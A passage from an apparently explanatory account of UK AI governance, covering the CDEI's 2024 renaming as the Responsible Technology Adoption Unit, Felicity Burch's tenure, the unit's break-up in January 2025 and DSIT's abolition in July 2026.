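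Organisations often need demographic data to detect bias. An employer that uses software to sift job applications cannot tell whether the software puts women at a disadvantage unless it knows which applicants are women. Testing for bias by ethnicity or disability is even harder, because many applicants would rather not disclose these characteristics. Oswald singled out a report on how organisations can access this demographic data as one of the CDEI's achievements. The two challenges were therefore related, since techniques that protect sensitive records could also make it safer to test for bias.

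### The change of name

On 6 February 2024 the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA). The government published its response to the consultation on its AI white paper the same day. DSIT's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* says the new name would "more accurately reflect its mission" to develop tools and techniques for the responsible adoption of AI in the public and private sectors. The announcement links this mission to the department's wider aim of sustaining economic growth.

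The new name was a fair description of the unit's work. Most of what Burch had talked about in October was meant to help organisations use AI, and the unit's task did not change. But the new name dropped "ethics" and also "centre", which had suggested a separate institution. The name suited Burch's interests, since she had campaigned for technology adoption at the CBI, though DSIT did not say who chose it.

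### Burch's last known dates in post

Burch stayed well beyond the 18 months in the original job advertisement. techUK (2024) lists her as the RTA's executive director on a page dated 29 March 2024 about a webinar on women in technology. The Whitehall & Industry Group (WIG), which brings civil servants and companies together, also advertised a talk by her that year in *Breakfast Briefing with Felicity Burch, Executive Director, Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*. She was to present the unit's latest work on AI assurance and take questions on how AI governance was changing.

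The latest dated evidence of her in the post is WIG's page for the recording of that briefing, dated 9 October 2024. The page lists her as executive director, but that may be the upload date, and the description of the event is largely the same as in the advertisement. She was therefore in post in March 2024 and may still have been there in October.

No announcement of her leaving date or next job has come to light, and the unit's closing statement in January 2025 does not mention her. DSIT's lists of its senior civil servants, published every few months, could narrow down when she left.

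### The end of the unit and of DSIT

The RTA kept its new name for less than a year. After the change of government in July 2024, ministers moved the central digital teams of the Cabinet Office into DSIT and merged them into an enlarged Government Digital Service (GDS). These included CDDO, the CDEI's partner on the transparency standard. On 22 January 2025 the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that other parts of DSIT would take over its work and staff:

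- **GDS** took the public sector work on responsible AI, algorithmic transparency and PETs, and put it next to CDDO's former data ethics team.
- **The AI Opportunities Unit**, a new team in DSIT, took AI assurance and the Manchester Prize, a government prize for AI innovation.
- **The Digital Inclusion team** took the research on public attitudes.

The aim was to place specialists close to the teams driving the adoption of AI. This clearly made sense for the transparency standard, which two organisations had shared and one now held. The case is less clear for research on public attitudes, which Burch had said underpinned much of the CDEI's work. It was now separate from both the transparency team and the assurance team. Assurance work also lost the organisation that had promised a thriving industry by the end of 2026, almost two years before that deadline.

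The same announcement said that GDS would set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. This would again give the government a standing group of advisers on much the same subject as the CDEI's board, which had closed sixteen months earlier.

DSIT lasted until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished it. *After DSIT*, from the Institute of Directors, a body for business leaders, reports the government's argument that technology should be part of every department's work instead of being confined to one. Others feared that no one would have clear responsibility for it, as had been the case before 2023. According to The Record, the business department was renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and Liz Lloyd, the minister who had led on cyber security, would hold posts there and at DCMS, the department where the CDEI had started.
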